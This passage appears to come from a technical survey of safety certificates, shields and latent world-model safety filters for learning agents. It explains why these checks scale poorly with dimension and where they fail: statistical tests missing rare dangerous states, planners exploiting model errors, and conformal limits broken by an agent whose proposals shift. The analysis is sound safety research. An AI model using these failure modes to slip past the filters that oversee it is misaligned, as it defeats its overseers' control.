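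In this system the copies don't affect each other, so engineers can certify |x| < 1 for each one separately, and the twelve small certificates together cover the whole region. Liu and colleagues used this kind of *decomposition* for their ten linked oscillators. Decomposition gets harder as the links get stronger. Suppose each copy is also pushed by k times the state of every other copy, and engineers want to keep them all within |x| ≤ 0.8. A copy at that boundary moves inwards at a rate of 0.288, so the pushes on it must add up to less than that. This means k can be almost 0.36 with one neighbour but has to stay below 0.033 with eleven. A quadrotor doesn't split up neatly, because its tilt determines its sideways acceleration.

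Engineers can also use a *reduced model*, which drops some variables and treats their effects as a disturbance. Fisac and colleagues modelled their quadrotor with only its height and vertical speed, which takes 10⁴ cells instead of 10²⁴. The certificate can't rule out a sideways crash into a wall, and the disturbance bound has to cover the effects of everything the model omits. The safe set shrinks quickly as that bound grows. For example, if the omitted effects could cancel nine tenths of a robot's braking, it would need ten times the stopping distance.

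### Wider error bounds and more sampled models

A Gaussian process learns only about points correlated with its measurements. If each measurement is informative across a fifth of each variable's range, 25 measurements can cover two variables, but twelve variables need 5¹², or about 244 million. The standard calculation uses a matrix with a row and a column for every measurement, so the matrix would have about 6 × 10¹⁶ entries.

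The error bounds also get wider. Vignola and colleagues multiply the model's standard deviation by

β = B + √( 2(γ + 1 + ln(d_x/δ)) )

where B limits the norm of the model's error, d_x is the number of state variables, δ is the allowed chance of failure, and γ is the most information that the measurements so far could have given. How fast γ grows depends on the kernel and on the number of inputs q, which counts both state and action variables. Leaving out constants, the standard upper bounds after N measurements are:

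| Kernel | Dynamics it suits | Growth of γ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | q ln N |
| Squared exponential | Very smooth | (ln N)^(q+1) |
| Matérn with smoothness ν | Less smooth | N^(q/(2ν+q)), times a logarithmic factor |

With a Matérn kernel (ν = 2.5), a fixed policy, B = 1, δ = 5% and 10,000 measurements, γ is about 14 for two state variables and 670 for twelve, if we ignore the constants and the logarithmic factor. The multiplier β is then about 7 for two variables and 38 for twelve, whereas the experiments with Gaussian processes mostly set it to 2 or 3.

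With twelve inputs, the squared exponential kernel's bound on γ is (ln N)¹³. This grows slowly for large N, but it is larger than N until N reaches about 10²². Until then, a cruder limit is more useful. With a prior standard deviation of 1 and noise of 0.1, each measurement can add at most 2.3 to γ.

Vignola and colleagues' proof that the agent finds a nearly optimal policy requires γ³ to grow more slowly than N. For a Matérn kernel with the growth rate in the table, this means that ν must be greater than the number of inputs, q. The common choice of ν = 2.5 is enough for two inputs but not for three. Even with two inputs, halving the permitted shortfall in reward multiplies the number of episodes in the theorem by about 16,000. A quadrotor with twelve state variables and four motors would need ν above 16, which assumes very smooth dynamics. Their safety theorem doesn't need this condition,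 so an agent could remain safe without ever learning to do its task well.

Engineers can reduce q by giving the model only the inputs that matter. In open air, a quadrotor's vertical acceleration depends on its thrust and tilt but hardly on its position, so they might leave position out. The error bounds would then be wrong near the floor, where the air pushed down by the propellers gives the quadrotor extra lift.

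Sampling the dynamics has its own problem with dimension. Vignola and colleagues' safety proof needs at least one sampled model that is within ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. To get one with probability 1 − δ, the agent has to draw

M ≥ ln δ / ln( 1 − e^(−d_x(B²/2 + φ(ζ))) )

models. The *small-ball exponent* φ(ζ) measures how rarely a random function from the prior stays close to zero: the probability that it stays within ζ everywhere is e^(−φ(ζ)). With B = 1 and φ = 1, the formula gives each coordinate of a sampled model a 22% chance of being close enough. Two coordinates are both close enough 5% of the time, and twelve are all close enough about once in 66 million draws. For δ = 5%, the agent needs 59 models in two dimensions and about 2 × 10⁸ in twelve. Doubling B raises these numbers to 1,200 and 10¹⁶.

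An exponent of 1 is also generous, because the proof restricts ζ to less than

σ Δ / ( √d_x · T² · C )

where σ is the noise, Δ is how far the safe seed stays below the cost budget, T is the length of an episode and C is the largest cost of a step. With σ = 0.1, Δ = 1, T = 100, C = 1 and twelve state variables, ζ has to be below 0.000003. If the prior has a standard deviation of 1, a random function comes that close to zero even at a single point only about twice in a million draws. That makes φ at least 13, and the agent would need more than 10⁷⁰ models.

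Vignola and colleagues call this a "worst-case" bound. With the far smaller numbers that worked in practice, the theorem no longer covers the policies the agent learns. The safe seed is still proved safe, because the proof holds under all the dynamics the prior allows, whichever ones the agent draws. A learned policy has a weaker, statistical guarantee. If it stays within budget on all 59 fresh models in a test, engineers can be 95% confident that it exceeds the budget on at most 5% of the models the prior would generate. Vignola and colleagues point out that such a result doesn't certify a particular real system, which may not resemble a typical draw from the prior.

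| State variables | Grid cells (100 per variable) | Sum-of-squares list (d = 4) | Sampled models (B = 1, φ = 1) | Share of the region certified by a quadratic V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 15 | 59 | 79% |
| 6 | 10¹² | 210 | 24,000 | 8% |
| 12 | 10²⁴ | 1,820 | 2 × 10⁸ | 0.03% |
| 50 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 316,251 | 10³³ | 10⁻²⁶% |

The last column is for independent copies of x′ = −x + x³.

### Loose bounds on neural networks

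A neural certificate can take a suitable shape without a long list of polynomial terms, but it still has to be verified. To bound B′ = ∇B · f, which is a sum of one product per state variable, Vertovec and colleagues replace each product with linear bounds. Each replacement can be off by up to half the product of the two factors' ranges. If both factors vary by 0.2 within a region, the error is up to 0.02 per product, or 0.04 in total in two dimensions and 0.24 in twelve. A barrier that satisfies its condition by a margin of 0.1 would pass in two dimensions, but in twelve the verifier might have to split the region.

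Splitting a region in half along every variable gives 4 pieces in two dimensions and 4,096 in twelve. Vertovec and colleagues' verifier examined 3 million regions for the pole on a cart, which has four state variables, so it made about 42 divisions per variable. At the same resolution, a system with twelve variables would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ regions, and checking them at the same speed would take 600 million years. They used an old graphics card, but with 100,000 times as much computing power it would still take 6,000 years. Their verifier splits regions only where it has to, so a barrier with generous margins could take much less time.

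Verifiers that rely on a Lipschitz constant have a similar problem. An easy way to get an upper limit on a network's slope is to multiply together the most that each layer can stretch its input. If four layers can each stretch it by a factor of 3, the limit is 81, though the true slope may never exceed 5. With a limit of 81, a point that passes with a margin of 0.5 certifies its neighbours up to a distance of 0.006, compared with 0.1 for a limit of 5. In twelve dimensions, covering the same volume then takes about 10¹⁴ times as many points. Training every layer to have a small slope tightens the limit, but it also restricts the shapes that the certificate can take.

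Kranzlmüller and colleagues argue that their set-based training scales well because the time for one round grows only quadratically with the width of the network. However, that time also grows in proportion to the number of pieces that cover the barrier's zero level. In twelve dimensions, a curved zero level has eleven dimensions, so ten pieces in each direction would make 10¹¹ pieces. The largest systems certified by 2026 were special cases. Kranzlmüller and colleagues' nine-variable system needed only a flat barrier, and the twenty variables in Liu and colleagues' system split into weakly linked pairs. Li and colleagues' quadrotor, which had neither advantage, had six variables.

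The monitor of Henzinger and colleagues avoids most of this work by checking only the states around the current one. With three pieces per variable, that neighbourhood still grows from 9 pieces in two dimensions to 531,441 in twelve. Bastani's filter simulates one path back to safety, so it barely depends on the size of the state space. But local checks can't guarantee in advance that the agent will be free to do its task, and on the simulated Hopper the learned policy never acted.

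Statistical tests avoid the problem of dimension, since 3,000 fresh samples support the same 0.1% limit however many variables there are. But they give up the guarantee about every state, and that loss matters more in high dimensions. A dangerous region that spans a tenth of each variable's range makes up 1% of all states in two dimensions and one part in 10¹² in twelve. With that many variables, the samples would almost certainly miss the region, but the agent might still go there.

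### When the model is wrong

Even if a verifier succeeds, a proof about learned dynamics applies to the real machine only while the model's error stays within the barrier's tolerance. For the one-dimensional barrier at |x| = 0.8, that tolerance was 0.288. For twelve copies of the system and a ball of the same radius, the tolerance for total error is still 0.288. But an error of 0.1 in every coordinate gives a total error of 0.14 in two dimensions and 0.35 in twelve, so the guarantee no longer follows in the twelve-dimensional case.

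Errors also grow as a filter predicts more steps ahead. If each step can stretch the distance between two states by 10%, a model that is wrong by 0.01 per step may be wrong by 0.57 after twenty steps. Vignola and colleagues avoid similar growth in their bound on the number of episodes by assuming that the noise is exactly Gaussian. They note that the bound would grow exponentially with episode length under a weaker assumption.

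Practical systems with many inputs usually replace the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks, as on Vignola and colleagues' race car. There is no general proof that the networks' disagreement bounds their error. Suppose an ensemble has five networks and, in the best case, the true value is distributed like a sixth network's prediction. For each coordinate, the true value then falls outside the range of the five predictions a third of the time. With twelve independent coordinates, all twelve true values fall inside their ranges less than 1% of the time. Wider bounds would help, but the right width depends on how wrong the networks are where there is no data. Gaussian processes can also be overconfident, as the early violations under Goodall and Belardinelli's shield suggest.

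Collisions break the assumption of smooth dynamics. Suppose a robot rolls towards a wall at 2 metres per second and bounces back at 1 metre per second. If two such robots are a millimetre apart, one may hit the wall by the next step while the other doesn't, and their velocities then differ by 3 metres per second. A Lipschitz constant would have to be at least 3,000 to allow for this, and it grows without limit as the gap shrinks. This need not matter for the press, since its certificate has to be right only up to the moment of contact, but a robot that walks or picks up parts makes contact all the time. Prajna and Jadbabaie give each mode its own barrier, which allows for such jumps. However, ten possible contacts can combine into up to 1,024 modes, and the engineers need to know when the robot switches between them.

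A planner makes all of these errors more dangerous because it searches for the plan that looks best. Suppose it compares 1,000 plans that each miss the safety requirement by 0.2, and the model's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Any one plan has only a 2.3% chance of looking safe. But the planner will pick the best-looking plan, which will appear, on average, to meet the requirement with 0.12 to spare. Accuracy measured on random plans is therefore weak evidence that the model is accurate on plans an agent has chosen by optimizing against it.

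### Filters that work from images

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter for failures that are easy to see but hard to describe with equations, such as spilling sweets from an open bag. It uses a *world model*, a set of neural networks that learn to predict what the robot will observe. An *encoder* compresses each camera image into a list of numbers called a *latent*, and another network predicts the next latent after each action. A classifier ℓ, trained on labelled images, is positive for safe latents and negative for failures. The filter then needs a safety function

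V(z) = min( ℓ(z), max V(z′) )

where z is the current latent, z′ is the predicted next one, and the maximum runs over the robot's actions. V is the smallest margin that the robot will have if it does its best to avoid failure, like the safety function of Fisac and colleagues. If V is above a small threshold at the latent predicted for the proposed action, the robot goes ahead. Otherwise it takes the action that a second network, trained to keep V high, chooses.

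In one simulation the latent state had 544 numbers, so a grid with 100 divisions per number would have 10¹⁰⁸⁸ cells. Nakamura and colleagues instead approximated V by reinforcement learning inside the world model. They first tested the method on a simulated car whose true safe set is known, using 250 starting states from which a perfect controller could avoid the obstacle. The image-based controller avoided it from 240 of them, and a controller trained the same way but given the car's exact state avoided it from 246.

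A simulated arm then had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced failures from 36% to 20%. On a real arm with a bag of Skittles, a policy trained on unsafe demonstrations spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it. Three of those four spills involved only one sweet each.

The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer and hold sweets of different weights. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder represented these bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but that the predictions were wrong because the M&M's bags moved differently.

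The paper acknowledges that the method has no formal assurances, since the world model, the classifier and the learned V can all be wrong. The world model also must be trained on failures before it can predict them. Its training data included 150 spills of sweets, but engineers could not reasonably break 150 presses to collect the same kind of data.

A model that lacks such data can wrongly predict a safe outcome. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a world model whose training data never shows a car entering a certain dangerous area. The model predicts that a car driving in will suddenly reappear somewhere safe. A safety function trained on these predictions rates the dangerous route as safe, and the filter's backup policy may learn to take it.

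Seo and colleagues therefore train an ensemble to predict the next latent and treat strong disagreement between its members as a failure in itself. They tested this on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three, with 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
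| Latent filter with uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Two methods that simply trained the safety function to be pessimistic, without measuring uncertainty, failed in 33% and 41% of runs.

Seo and colleagues set the limit on disagreement by *conformal prediction*, which uses a separate set of recorded examples to choose a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. This guarantee limits how often the filter treats a familiar situation as unfamiliar, but not how often it accepts a dangerous one. In a test with a simulated car, raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states that the filter recognised from 95% to 43%. They also warn that the world model can be wrong in familiar situations, and that a separate ensemble may not reflect the world model's true uncertainty.

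*When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a filter that becomes more cautious after bad predictions. It compares each predicted latent with the one the encoder later produces, builds a set of plausible latents from the recent errors, and uses the lowest safety value in that set. Adaptive conformal inference, the underlying method, controls only a long-run average of errors, and it can react to a mistake only after the robot has made it. The safety values also come from the same world model.

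Conformal prediction can limit missed dangers too, if the engineers have examples of them. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) uses recorded *hazards*, which are actions that take the system from a recoverable state to one from which the backup policy can't recover. The filter gives every action a danger score. With 999 recorded hazards and a target of 1%, the engineers set the threshold at the tenth-lowest hazard score, and the filter refuses any action that scores at or above it. The chance that it accepts a new hazard is then at most 1%, whatever the number of dimensions. This holds even if the score is a poor measure of danger, though the filter then refuses more safe actions.

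To limit the chance of accepting a hazard to 1%, the engineers need at least 99 recorded hazards. A limit of 0.01% requires at least 9,999. The limit applies to each hazard, not to a whole run, so under the 1% limit an agent that proposes 500 hazards could have five accepted on average. The new hazards must also come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. This condition can fail soon after calibration because an agent that is still learning keeps changing which actions it proposes.

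Even a perfect classifier can't separate two states that have the same latent. If the factory robot is 1 metre from the press, it can stop in time at 1 metre per second but not at 2. A single photograph looks the same in both cases, so a filter that uses only the photograph has to accept both or refuse both. According to earlier results that Mootz and colleagues summarise, a certificate computed on the latent holds for the real system only with two extra margins, one for errors in the predicted latents and one for how much safety can differ between states with the same latent.

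Engineers can't calculate the second margin without knowing the true state, so Mootz and colleagues use data to estimate what share of safe actions a filter must refuse because of ambiguity. They group recorded actions with similar latents and actions, then measure the *overlap*, the share of safe actions whose group also contains a hazard. If 200 out of 1,000 safe actions are in such groups, the overlap is 20%. A filter that makes one decision per group must refuse at least 20% of the safe actions to refuse every recorded hazard. They compared three designs on a simulated navigation task: a classifier added to an existing world model, a world model trained partly on safety labels, and a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap. At the same conformal limit, its filter refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals.

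An agent with an impact penalty would also benefit from a separate encoder for its safety filter. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues' agent computed its side goal from an image compressed to a single number. If a safety filter used the same compressed image, any object the encoder left out would be missing from both the penalty and the filter.
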